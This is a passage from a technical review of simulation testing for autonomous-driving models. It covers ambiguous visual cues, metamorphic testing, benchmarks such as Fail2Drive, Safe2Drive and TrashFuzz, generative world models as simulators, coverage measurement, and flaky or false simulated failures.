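An ambiguous cue is a familiar object whose meaning for the driver depends on the context. This differs from a rare object, such as a truck loaded with trees, which is hard for a driving model because it rarely appears in training data. A cone in the car's own lane is an obstacle, while the same cone in the next lane usually requires no reaction. A stop sign in a billboard photo and a traffic light on the back of a truck don't control traffic, even though they look real. A wall with a road printed on it can look like open road. One cue can also overrule another, as when a police officer's raised palm means stop even though the light is green.

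A tester can create most of these cues without an image generator, by moving a cone or sign that the simulator already contains or by putting a photo on a flat surface. Deciding how the car should respond to a cue is harder than creating it.

### Changing only the cue

As with inserted pedestrians, testers run the same scene with and without the cue. Before the runs, they state how the two results should relate, including whether the change should affect the driving. This expected relationship is called a metamorphic relation.

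Suppose a car drives along an empty lane at 10 metres per second. The tester adds a row of cones in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side, and runs the scene again. The cones don't change the right action, so the relation might allow the speed to differ by up to 0.5 metres per second and the path by up to 20 centimetres. A car that passes the cones at 9.8 metres per second satisfies the relation, but one that slows to 6 violates it.

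In the other kind of pair, the tester moves one cone to the middle of the car's own lane, so the car's action has to change. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and the cone 0.4 metres, the car must either stop in time or shift its path by more than 1.1 metres, half their combined width. A shift of 30 centimetres violates the relation because the car hits the cone.

A test suite needs both kinds of pair, because a system that ignored all cones would pass only the first pair, and one that swerved for every cone would pass only the second.

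With a metamorphic relation, the tester doesn't need to know the ideal speed for passing a row of cones, but a car can be wrong in both runs and still pass the test. For example, a car that runs a real red light both with and without a misleading poster beside the road passes because its behaviour hasn't changed.

The relation can also be wrong. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes a relation that requires the car to slow down when day turns to night. Another requires a car that is avoiding an obstacle to keep its steering unchanged when the tester adds more road users. Both are reasonable defaults, but a car that is already moving very slowly need not slow down further at night, and an added cyclist may be in the path the car was about to take.

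Testers also need to repeat both runs of a pair, since CARLA can give different results for identical runs. When Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same traffic settings, they got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2.

### Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, covering 17 classes of scenario. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road, 219 metres long on average, with the same traffic. One has a standard CARLA situation or no special situation, and the other introduces a change. The changes rearrange existing objects and add new ones, including 17 animals, photos of a running child and of a red traffic light, and walls large enough to block a road.

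A rule-based expert succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them can be completed. The seven learned models did much worse. Their average success rate fell from 63% to 48%, a relative drop of 22.8%.

Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, list results for newer models, two of which appear at the end of this table.

| Driving model | Success on standard routes | Success on changed routes | Relative drop |
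|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TF++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| TFv6 (newer) | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.3% |
| BridgeDrive (newer) | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% |

The newer models succeed more often on both kinds of route, but their relative drop is about the same as the original average.

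Gerstenecker and colleagues sort the 17 classes into four groups and analyse them for HiP-AD, SimLingo, TF++ and PlanT 2.0, the four strongest of the original models. They use the harmonic mean of driving score (DS) and success rate (SR), 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR), which is low if either is low.

| What the changed route tests | Example | Right response | Average drop in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
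| Ignoring irrelevant objects | Construction site in the next lane, red light printed on an advertisement | Drive on | 4% |
| Braking for an unfamiliar reason | A deer crosses instead of a pedestrian | Slow down or stop | 7% |
| Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle | A car parked at an odd angle | Steer around it | 34% |
| Behaviour rarely shown in training | The whole road is blocked | Stop and wait | 54% |

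The models did best on tests with irrelevant objects, but this is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that only follows its lane passes most of these tests without recognising the objects. TF++ had the highest score on these tests, 93.7, but scored only 47.2 on tests where the car had to do something new.

### A blocked road and a printed one

In the fully blocked scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales close the entire road. The car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5%, even though it receives the exact position of every object. TF++, the only one of the four with lidar, lost 26.7%. In one failure, TF++ detected the vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed.

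*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* reports a similar pattern in another simulator. A model called DiffusionDrive had detected the other road user before 95.9% of its collisions, so better detection alone would not have prevented most of them.

In the wall scenario, a large wall blocks the road, and in four of five cases it carries a full-size photo of a road. The harmonic mean of all four models fell from about 100 to zero, meaning no run succeeded. At one of the printed walls, SimLingo planned a path along the road in the photo and reported a vehicle that was part of the picture.

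The photo can't explain all of these failures, because the remaining wall showed only bricks. A printed picture doesn't fool lidar, so TF++ still received data showing something solid across the road. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that the models fall back on following the lane in new situations. Their training included only obstacles that they could drive around, so they never had to wait for a blocked road to clear.

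Comparing the two routes in each pair cannot separate the effect of the picture from the effect of this missing behaviour. The other route is an ordinary road without an obstacle, so adding the wall changes both what the car sees and what it has to do. A better test would compare a printed wall with a blank wall in the same place.

### Inferring a shortcut

The best evidence for what the models rely on comes from scenarios that remove part of a familiar scene. A standard CARLA construction site has a large warning sign and traffic cones. When the cones were removed and the sign still blocked the lane, PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell from 100 to zero. The model had the sign's exact position, so the failure cannot be a vision problem. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to change lanes for cones rather than for a blocked lane.

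The opposite test supports this. PlanT 2.0 made a wide evasive manoeuvre when a single mailbox was placed on the centre line, where it blocked nothing. The mailbox stood about where a cone would stand at a construction site. The model therefore failed to avoid a real obstacle when there were no cones, but avoided a harmless object in a cone's position. Either result alone could have other explanations, but together they make a strong case.

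The warning sign seems to be the important cue for TF++, since the model's harmonic mean fell from 33 to zero without the sign. This evidence is weaker, because TF++ did badly at construction sites even with the sign.

The short descriptions SimLingo generates of its own driving offer another clue. When pedestrians walked along the road ahead, it often described following a car or cyclist that wasn't there, and it collided in 87% of runs. It had apparently learned to follow vehicles but not people.

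These shortcuts work in training because CARLA's scenarios are repetitive. The standard parked-car scenario always places the car in the same position, and pedestrians appear only when they matter to the scenario. A model trained on real traffic would probably learn different shortcuts, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their results transfer directly to real roads.

Training can remove one shortcut and create another. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) let SimLingo drive in CARLA, had an expert take over when it failed or was about to, and then trained it on the expert's corrections. Its success rate on Fail2Drive's changed routes rose from 55% to 66%. It now succeeded on 80% of the routes with fully blocked roads, but still on only 20% of those with walls. On routes with a construction site off to the right, which it should have ignored, it succeeded 60%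 of the time, compared with 100% on the same routes without one. Zhong and colleagues suspect that it had become too cautious around construction sites. Each class has only about six pairs of routes on average, so the percentages for individual classes are rough, but they show why a developer who teaches a model to stop should also test whether it keeps going when it should.

### Lawful bins and misread traffic lights

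Fail2Drive's designers chose each cue by hand. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents TrashFuzz, a fuzzer that searches for cues automatically by rearranging ordinary roadside objects such as bins, benches and trees. TrashFuzz tests Baidu's Apollo in the LGSVL simulator.

To keep the layouts realistic, TrashFuzz enforces 12 placement rules. Most come from Singapore's street and greenery guidelines, and the rest from waste companies. For example, a tree must stand at least 3 metres from a lamp post, and bins must be at least half a metre apart. When Sun and colleagues placed seven objects at random, only 1.6% of the layouts satisfied all the rules.

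TrashFuzz checks the car's driving against 24 Chinese traffic laws, written as formulas that a computer can evaluate. Each formula gives a margin. If the speed limit is 100 km/h and the car's top speed is 90, the margin is 10. A margin of zero or less counts as a violation. TrashFuzz changes each object in a layout, simulates the variants and calculates how much the margin changes relative to the size of each change. It bases the next layout on the change with the largest effect.

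Apollo broke 15 of the 24 laws. In most cases it hesitated or failed to proceed, for instance when it mistook a bin for a pedestrian and waited for it to cross. In the most dangerous case, an arrangement of bins made Apollo read a red light as green.

Some of these violations may have nothing to do with the objects. Sun and colleagues divide the 24 laws into 82 ways of breaking them. Apollo broke the laws in 7 ways on average with no added objects, in about 13 with one object and in about 20 with seven. The objects seem to matter, but if the baseline without objects had fewer runs than the 620 allowed for each search, part of the increase comes from the extra runs. The figure of 15 laws has no baseline without objects, so it may include laws that Apollo would have broken on an ordinary street.

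Sun and colleagues attribute the misread lights to an overloaded perception system, but the computer running the test could have caused such an overload. They ran Apollo and the simulator on separate machines, kept the average delay below 0.1 seconds and reproduced each problem at least three times. This makes a one-off glitch unlikely, but a low average doesn't rule out a long delay when the car reads the light.

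### Work zones in three kinds of weather

In a work zone, barrels and cones can override the painted lane lines, so a car that follows the paint may drive into the construction area. Deployed robotaxis have had trouble with construction zones. For *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) built 75 work-zone routes with merges, detours and exits in CARLA, based on a state transport authority's guidelines. They added 10 routes with jaywalkers and 15 with people hidden behind vehicles or buildings.

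On the work-zone routes, SimLingo, which uses only cameras, succeeded 40% of the time, and LEAD, a version of TFv6 that also has lidar and radar, succeeded 35% of the time. Over all 100 routes, their driving scores were 41 and 40, far below the 85 and 95 they reach on the standard Bench2Drive benchmark. But the benchmark uses different routes, so it is unclear how much of the drop the cones caused.

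The next table counts the routes on which each problem occurred, for all three types of scenario together.

| Model and weather | Hit a fixed object | Left the lane | Got stuck | Ran a red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAD, clear day (34 routes) | 9 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| LEAD, foggy dusk (33) | 10 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| LEAD, stormy night (33) | 7 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| SimLingo, clear day (34) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
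| SimLingo, foggy dusk (33) | 4 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| SimLingo, stormy night (33) | 16 | 12 | 9 | 2 |

SimLingo hit fixed objects on almost half of the stormy routes and less than a fifth of the clear ones. LEAD showed no such increase, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its lidar and radar. This is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways. The route counts add up to 100, so each route apparently ran in only one kind of weather. Some of the difference between stormy and clear results may therefore come from the routes.

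Seven of the nine red-light violations happened on a clear day, when the lights were easiest to see. Sahu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have trouble deciding when a visible light applies to them. The numbers are small, though, and a car that gets stuck before a junction can't run the light there.

### When competent drivers disagree

Hitting a cone that blocks the lane is clearly wrong, but many ambiguous cues have no obviously correct response. One competent driver will pass a crowd on the pavement at normal speed, while another will slow down a little. Researchers call the difficulty of deciding what counts as correct the oracle problem. For such cues, a test should accept a set of actions.

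Comparing the sets of acceptable actions for the two runs of a pair shows whether the test can determine if the car made a mistake. If an officer waves traffic through a red light, the car should go carefully, and without the officer it should wait. The two sets don't overlap, so the car must act differently in each run. A traffic light carried on a truck doesn't change the set. The car may keep its speed or slow slightly, but it shouldn't make an emergency stop. If someone is standing near a crossing and looking at a phone, a driver could reasonably give way or pass slowly. Passing slowly would also be acceptable with nobody there, so a car that passes slowly in both runs has not necessarily made a mistake.

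Fail2Drive accepts any behaviour that completes the route without an infraction. A car behind pedestrians, for example, may follow them at a safe distance or overtake safely. But harmless behaviour can still count as an infraction. When stickers or snow partly covered a stop sign, SimLingo's stop violations rose from 6% to 33% of runs. It usually did stop, but too far from the line for CARLA to count it. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 also drove about 10% slower near irrelevant objects. Gerstenecker and colleagues treat this as a sign of uncertainty, although it might also be sensible caution.

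TrashFuzz uses traffic law as a more objective oracle, but counting broken laws gives waiting for a bin the same weight as running a red light. The choice of country is also a judgement, and TrashFuzz combines Singaporean street layouts with Chinese traffic law.

*AutoMT* (2025) describes a method that uses language models to turn traffic rules into metamorphic relations. Three testing experts then rated how well each relation matched its rule. Their ratings can catch a bad translation, but they don't show that the rule applies in a particular scene, such as when an officer has overruled the light. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes tests that keep generated images within the ODD and allow the two results to differ by up to a limit that someone has to choose.

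Safe2Drive's own measure, the SafeDriving Score, depends heavily on such choices. It halves the score when a car hits a cone or similar object and takes off a fifth for each collision without prior braking. These and the other driving penalties lowered LEAD's average only from 40.0 to 36.9. Sahu and colleagues then multiplied the result by a comfort rating of 0.321, so the final score of 11.85 mostly reflects jerky driving.

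In one of their examples, it is also unclear whether the crash was avoidable. On a stormy night, a running child became visible to SimLingo 0.65 seconds before the car hit her at 35.9 km/h. At that speed, the car travels about 6.5 metres in that time, less than the 8.3 metres of braking distance in the earlier pedestrian example. If SimLingo made a mistake, it was probably driving too fast for the conditions, which an oracle that checks only the braking would miss.

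Bulat and colleagues deal with disagreement more openly, by excluding from decision accuracy the left-turn gaps that only a car already moving could use. PlanT 2.0 and HiP-AD took every such gap, while the rule-based expert took none because it always starts from rest. Both choices are defensible, although the boundaries of this middle group are still a convention.

None of these experiments establishes how driving models respond to a police officer's hand signals. Fail2Drive's 17 classes include no hand signals, TrashFuzz moves only stationary objects, and few of ExceptionDrive's scenes involve signals or traffic rules. Testing this would require animating the gesture and deciding how long a car may take to obey it.

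## What do generative world models add, and how are their outputs checked?

Most of the generated-image tests described so far were open-loop. Because a world model keeps generating new images as the ego vehicle moves, testers can use it to run closed-loop tests in scenes that nobody has recorded. But the simulator is then also a learned model, and it causes some of the failures itself.

### One round of the loop

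NVIDIA's world model OmniDreams supplies camera images to AlpaSim, the company's open-source driving simulator. A test starts with one image per camera, a text prompt such as "rain at dusk", and a map that shows the lanes, signs and traffic lights and marks each road user with a box (*NVIDIA OmniDreams*, 2026).

The driving model plans a path from the first images. AlpaSim moves the ego vehicle along that path and the other road users along theirs. It then sends all the positions to the server that runs OmniDreams. The server draws a sketch of what each camera would see, with lines for lanes and blocks for cars. OmniDreams turns the sketches into realistic video, using the frames it has already generated so that a red van stays red. The driving model receives the new frames and plans again.

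The four-camera version of OmniDreams generates 16 frames (0.53 seconds of video) at a time and needs the ego vehicle's path for that whole period in advance. In NVIDIA's comparison of simulators, the driving models could therefore change their plans only every 0.53 seconds, instead of the usual 0.1 seconds. At 10 metres per second, the longer interval can add more than 4 metres to the distance the car covers before it reacts. The car in the earlier example needed 13.3 metres to stop, so it would have stopped for a pedestrian who appeared 15 metres ahead. With the longer interval, it might hit her simply because the simulator generates video in batches.

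### Leaving the recorded path

AlpaSim normally gets its images from NuRec, which uses neural reconstruction. NuRec fits many small, soft-edged 3D blobs to the recordings from a real drive until the blobs reproduce the recorded images. The result is very realistic when viewed from the recording car's positions. But if the ego vehicle swerves into the next lane, NuRec has to show surfaces that the cameras never recorded, and the images become blurred, with ghost copies of objects and missing areas.

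NVIDIA measured this by taking the paths that cars drove in closed-loop tests and replaying each one in both simulators. It scored the videos by Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated clips with those of real ones; lower is better. Close to the recorded path, the two simulators scored about the same. Further away, NuRec's score quickly got much worse, while OmniDreams's score stayed fairly stable.

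This score measures only how realistic the video looks. Where a reconstruction leaves a visible gap, a generator fills it with something plausible that may be wrong. Generation also takes far more computing power than reconstruction. OmniDreams produces 12 frames a second for four cameras on one NVIDIA GB300 processor and 48 on four processors, while real time requires 30. NVIDIA also trained a version of OmniDreams to repair NuRec's damaged images, combining the recorded geometry with the generator's ability to fill gaps.

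### The Waymo World Model

In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 had been trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce the camera images and lidar data that its cars would record. Waymo started with Genie 3 because a simulator trained only on its fleet's recordings learns from limited experience. Waymo's examples of scenes beyond that experience include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

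Engineers can control the simulation through driving actions, scene layout and text. They can replay a recorded event with different driving actions to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can edit the layout to add road users, alter the road or change the traffic lights. They can use a text prompt to change the weather or time of day, or to describe a new scene. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into simulated camera and lidar data.

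Waymo says this conversion gives the most realistic and factual results because it starts from real footage. This implies that scenes generated only from text are less certain to be realistic. Their lidar data are especially hard to check. Genie 3 learned from flat video, so the simulated laser reflections from an elephant are extrapolated from other objects Waymo's cars have scanned. They may be accurate, but Waymo probably has no lidar recording of an elephant to compare them with.

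Waymo launched the model without benchmark results or independent evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, and no one appears to have published an evaluation since. Waymo has presumably tested the model internally, but outsiders can't tell how often the generated scenes contain what the engineers asked for, or whether failures in those scenes predict failures on the road.

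### What NVIDIA and Wayve report

NVIDIA ran four driving models through 501 scenes of 20 seconds each, once with images from NuRec and once with images from OmniDreams. The models ranked in the same order both times by total number of collisions and departures from the road. NVIDIA concludes that OmniDreams is a faithful substitute for the real world when comparing driving models.

The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Three of the four driving models were versions of Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras, and almost any usable simulator would rank them in that order. NVIDIA made the fourth from OmniDreams, which could have given it an advantage in that simulator, although it also came first with NuRec. A harder test would include unrelated driving models, such as the small camera-only model that outperforms Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, according to KE:SAI's *Learning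 to Drive in a Day* (2026).

NVIDIA also counted incidents only while the ego vehicle was within 4 metres of the recorded path, where NuRec is most reliable and therefore a reasonable stand-in for reality. This excludes large deviations, which are where testers most need a generator. Two simulators can also agree on the ranking even if the collisions happen in different scenes, so the result doesn't show that any particular failure in OmniDreams is real.

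Video quality also declines during a run. Over a 20-second run, the Fréchet video distance for OmniDreams rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. NVIDIA says the quality remains decent even after minutes, but a collision late in a run still deserves more suspicion than an early one.

The British company Wayve develops a series of world models called GAIA. *GAIA-2* (2025) presents a model that generates video for several cameras at once and is meant to simulate both common and rare situations. The evidence for its successor, GAIA-3, so far consists of company statements. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that, according to Wayve's early studies, simulated tests closely match real driving and testers reject only a fifth as many synthetic tests as before. The drop in rejections is hard to interpret without the original rate, since it could be from 50% to 10%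 or from 5% to 1%. EVMagz reports that Wayve and the University of Warwick are using British government funding to investigate whether models like GAIA-3 are suitable for formal safety evaluation.

### Errors that change a test result

A generator may not produce what the tester asked for. A prompt for a pedestrian crossing in the rain at night might yield a dry street in daylight with nobody on it. If the car drives on safely, a tester who hasn't checked the scene will record that it passed the pedestrian test.

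Inputs can also conflict. When someone edits an unusual animal into the first image for OmniDreams without adding a box to the map, the generated video often shows artefacts and inconsistent motion. NVIDIA therefore trained a variant with some boxes missing, and it learned to keep such objects moving plausibly. But an object without a box has no position in AlpaSim, so a collision check based on the boxes would miss it.

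Objects in generated scenes can change or disappear, especially after something hides them. If a pedestrian walks behind a van and never comes out, the car passes a test it might have failed. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026) describes a world model with an explicit memory for its surroundings. In 60 driving scenarios, 15 experts rated it significantly better than the strongest rival at keeping road users recognisable after they had been out of sight. *WorldLens* (2026) checked appearance automatically, by running a classifier on vehicles from several world models. The classifier's average confidence was between 24% and 34% for five of the models. Classifiers aren't certain about real vehicles either, so these figures are better for comparing models than as error rates.

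Impossible motion is harder to spot. On a slippery road where tyres can slow a car by at most 3 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs almost 17 metres to stop. If the generated video shows it stopping in 8 metres, the braking looks adequate and the test can miss a collision. *VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 video models for such errors. The study combined CARLA's images with CarSim, a detailed simulator of tyres and suspension, to create reference videos with five vehicle types, four levels of grip and four speeds. It then estimated the vehicle's motion in each generated video and compared that motion with the reference.

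Ten of the 12 models came within 20% of the reference score for the vehicle's path. None reached 92% of the reference score for dynamic consistency, which covers whether the acceleration is physically possible and whether it changes correctly with speed, grip and vehicle type. Visual quality was only weakly related to correct motion, so a tester can't judge the physics by how good the video looks. The reference videos came from CARLA and showed the car from outside, which may have disadvantaged models trained on real dashcam footage. OmniDreams avoids part of the problem of incorrect motion because AlpaSim, not the video generator, calculates the ego vehicle's path.

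The generator's training data also affect what it predicts in rare situations. Most driving recordings come from competent human drivers, who hardly ever accelerate towards a pedestrian, so a generator trained on them has few examples of what follows. It might make the pedestrian jump aside because people and cars almost always miss each other in the recordings. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the action-coverage gap. The training data support the model's predictions only for combinations of situation and action that the recorded drivers produced. This is a serious problem for safety tests, because the worse a driving system behaves, the further its actions are from the training data.

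*ZYT-World* (2026) requires a world model to match the production car's lenses, resolution, pixel statistics and number of cameras. If the generated images differ from those of the real cameras, the driving model may misread even a perfectly generated scene, and the test will count this as a perception error.

### Testing the simulator first

*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford HAI policy brief, says that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging whether a world model is suitable for safety-critical use. Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels, and a world model has to meet each one before it can claim the next.

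| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The generated video looks realistic and stable |
| L1 | Different driving actions lead to correspondingly different videos |
| L2 | Reactions match reality within stated conditions and a stated length of run, and the simulator refuses inputs outside them |
| L3 | Testers can tell the simulator's failures from those of the driving system |
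| L4 | Results in the simulator predict results on the road |

They applied the lower levels to two open models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. Each model received 400 commands, split evenly among eight manoeuvres such as curving left or stopping. A separate network then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the generated video.

Vista's videos looked more realistic than Epona's, with a Fréchet video distance of 151 against 159 (lower is better). But Vista carried out the right manoeuvre only 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona and 12.5% expected by chance. Both models were poor at simulating starts and stops, a serious weakness when testing whether a car brakes to a halt.

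The error also grew with time. Vista's average deviation from the commanded path stayed within 1.8 metres, half the width of an American lane, for 1.6 seconds, and Epona's for 3.2 seconds. In the pedestrian example, the car takes about 2.2 seconds to react and brake to a standstill, so a test in Vista would run past 1.6 seconds before the car stopped. An error of 1.8 metres is also large compared with the 5-metre band in which that car's failures were avoidable.

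Two models are too few to establish how often realism and command-following diverge. The models also went through slightly different procedures, and newer ones may do much better. But the one clear reversal shows that a good visual score doesn't guarantee that a simulator follows commands. Oefinger and colleagues compared the videos with the commands and not with real cars, so neither model has reached L2. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the five levels are sufficient or in the right order. NVIDIA's ranking experiment resembles the evidence for L4, except that it used another simulator instead of real driving.

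### From requested to valid coverage

Validating the simulator doesn't remove the need to check individual runs. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, present a method for doing this and for deciding when to stop testing. The tester first lists the conditions to cover, such as a cyclist in fog. After the runs, WM-Cov records which conditions actually occurred and which of them have valid evidence. It then calculates three ratios:

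realised coverage = requested conditions that occurred / all requested conditions

validity ratio = conditions with valid evidence / all conditions that occurred

valid coverage = requested conditions with valid evidence / all requested conditions

Suppose a tester combines five kinds of weather with four traffic situations and writes a prompt for each of the 20 combinations, so requested coverage is 100%. In four runs, the generator leaves out the requested rain or cyclist. In another eight, what the prompt requested appears, but an error in the scene invalidates the result. For instance, a pedestrian vanishes before the car reaches her, or a van appears from nowhere and the car hits it.

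| Stage | Conditions | Share of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 20 | 100% |
| Realised | 16 | 80% |
| Valid | 8 | 40% |

A report that counted prompts would show full coverage, although only eight conditions had a usable test. The vanishing pedestrian is the more dangerous error because nobody has an obvious reason to review a run that the car passed. The false collision with the van will probably make an engineer look at the recording.

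WM-Cov gives each run one of six labels to decide what is valid. Valid failures, valid dangerous situations without a confirmed failure, and valid safe runs all count as evidence. Repeats of a known failure count once towards the number of failure types. Runs don't count if the requested condition didn't appear or if a defect in the generator, simulator or map caused the outcome.

The tester may stop when three quantities have become small enough over the most recent runs:

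growth in valid coverage < ε_c

number of new types of valid failure < ε_f

width of the uncertainty interval for the failure probability < ε_p

The tester chooses the three limits. The share of artefacts must also be below a threshold, and every required condition must have evidence. If a driving system fails in about 10% of valid runs and the tester wants a 95% interval no more than 10 percentage points wide, meeting the third condition takes about 140 valid runs. At the example's rate of eight valid runs per 20 requests, that means about 350 requests.

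Those runs have to be a random sample. When WM-Cov draws from a pool of existing runs, it selects risky ones more often, so the failure rate among its selections will be too high. In their demonstration, Cui and colleagues decided to stop after 66 runs based only on coverage, new failure types and artefacts, without the uncertainty interval. The runs came from a pool they had built to resemble a world model's output.

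### What the WM-Cov experiments establish

Cui and colleagues first applied the method to 1,219 apparently dangerous events from TeraSim, which runs on a conventional traffic simulator. They labelled 230 as valid failures, 299 as valid dangerous situations and 690, more than half, as artefacts with no value as evidence. They then compared ways of choosing 100 events from this pool.

| Selection method | Valid failures | Artefacts | Coverage |
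|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 100 | 0 | 9% |
| Widest coverage | 17 | 58 | 24% |
| WM-Cov | 99 | 0 | 23% |

WM-Cov found almost as many valid failures as the first method and achieved almost as much coverage as the second. But its score directly penalises artefacts, so its success at avoiding them depends on whether they were identified correctly. When Cui and colleagues checked the labels of 141 runs, they found no errors in how artefacts were identified, but the exact labels agreed in only 41% of cases, mostly because of disagreement over which failures were duplicates. The number of distinct failures is therefore much less certain than the number of artefacts.

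The experiment with a neural world model used DriveArena, a simulator in which one program controls the traffic and checks for collisions, and a generator called WorldDreamer produces the camera images. Cui and colleagues tested two driving models, UniAD and VAD, with six prompts, including night rain, cyclists in fog and a construction site. They requested 15 runs for each combination of driving model, prompt and run length, 360 in total. Of the 360 runs, 304 (84%) were fully realised and the other 56 produced only partial records.

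| Driving model | Fully realised, 5-second runs | Fully realised, 7.5-second runs |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 84 of 90 | 58 of 90 |
| VAD | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |

UniAD's low figure for longer runs comes partly from the 15 runs with the default cloudy prompt, in which it never responded. Without them, it completed 58 of 75 longer runs, or 77%, close to VAD's 80%. Those 15 runs contained no collisions, but counting them as safe would be misleading because UniAD did not drive in them. In a smaller check on other routes, 74 of 80 requests were fully realised.

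"Fully realised" here means only that the simulator and the driving model produced a complete closed-loop record. Cui and colleagues did not check whether the images contained the rain, fog or cyclists in the prompts, and they did not sort the 304 runs into valid and invalid. The 84% is therefore a completion rate, and the valid coverage of these tests is unknown.

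## Which simulated failures are real?

A fuzzer saves every run that its oracle marks as a failure, whether or not the driving system was to blame. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) defines a false alarm as a simulated failure that would not happen in reality. False alarms waste engineers' time. The opposite error, false confidence, occurs when the real car would fail but the simulated car does not, because the simulation is easier than reality.

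A reported failure can be false or uninformative for at least five reasons, and each calls for a different check.

| Problem | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator bug | The simulator reports a collision between cars that never touched | Compare the report with the recorded positions |
| Result changes on rerun | A cut-in ends in a crash on one run but not on the next | Repeat the run and estimate the failure rate |
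| Unrealistic sensor data | A wet road reflects light as no real road would | Compare with recordings from the real sensor |
| Implausible road user | A car changes lane in half a second | Compare its motion with tyre limits and real drivers |
| Unavoidable crash | A pedestrian appears 5 metres ahead | Put a model of a careful driver in the same situation |

### Crashes that the collision detector misses

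Most fuzzers rely on the simulator's built-in collision detector to identify crashes. *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) searches for crashes that CARLA's detector fails to report. It starts from scenarios that are certain to end in a crash, such as a car travelling at 20 metres per second behind one travelling at 10, then changes the distance, speed and angle in small steps. After each run, it measures how much the 3D boxes around the two road users overlapped, and records a missed collision if the overlap exceeded a set amount and CARLA reported nothing.

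In 36 hours, ICSFuzz found 473 collisions, of ten types, that the CARLA simulator failed to report. DriveFuzz, given the same overlap check, found 12, of three types. In one missed collision, the corner of the ego vehicle hit a bicycle's rear wheel and knocked the bicycle over. CARLA's developers confirmed all the missed collisions and quickly fixed some of the bugs.

These numbers do not give the share of crashes that CARLA misses in an ordinary test, because ICSFuzz searches for missed crashes and many of the 473 scenarios may share a bug. The overlap check can also indicate a collision when the cars haven't touched, since each box is slightly larger than the rounded car inside it. But the check takes little compute, and although ICSFuzz looks only for missed collisions, testers can also use it to flag reported collisions between boxes that are metres apart, which are just as suspicious.

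### The same test with a different result

A test is flaky if it passes on one run and fails on another with the same scenario and driving system. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran randomly generated tests ten times each, using CARLA and BeamNG, a simulator that models how car bodies deform. In four of the five set-ups, they checked whether the car stayed in its lane, kept clear of other vehicles, kept clear of fixed objects and reached its destination. In the fifth, they checked only whether it stayed in its lane. The ranges in the table span the results for the different requirements.

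| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Tests with changing verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1,000 | 4% to 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 1,000 | 0% to 6% |
| CARLA, TransFuser (end-to-end) | 100 | 0% to 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 22% to 74% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |

Even when few tests give inconsistent results, those tests can account for most of the failures. In the Pylot set-up, 66 of the 1,000 tests broke the rule on keeping clear of other vehicles at least once in ten runs, and in 64 tests the verdict on that rule changed between runs. Almost every test that failed apparently also passed at least once. When Amini and colleagues ran each test once, they found only 19 of these failures.

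A flaky failure can still be real. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests in CARLA and found only one that was physically impossible, in which the streets vanished from under the car. In 28 tests, the runs all looked like normal driving with small differences, such as the car hitting another vehicle in some runs and missing it in others. In the remaining 11, a vehicle became unstable, usually by suddenly spinning around. Amini and colleagues count these 11 as possible failures of the driving system. The simulator may have caused some of them, because a controller can lose control of a simulated car if the simulator delivers its inputs at the wrong rate.

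*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a later study by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, ran TF++ ten times on each of the 220 routes in CARLA's Bench2Drive benchmark. It counted a route as flaky if the number of violations changed between runs, which happened on 96 routes (43.6%). The verdict itself need not change, so a route is flaky even if the car fails both times but hits one vehicle on the first run and two on the second. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator tested with a different driving model, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky.

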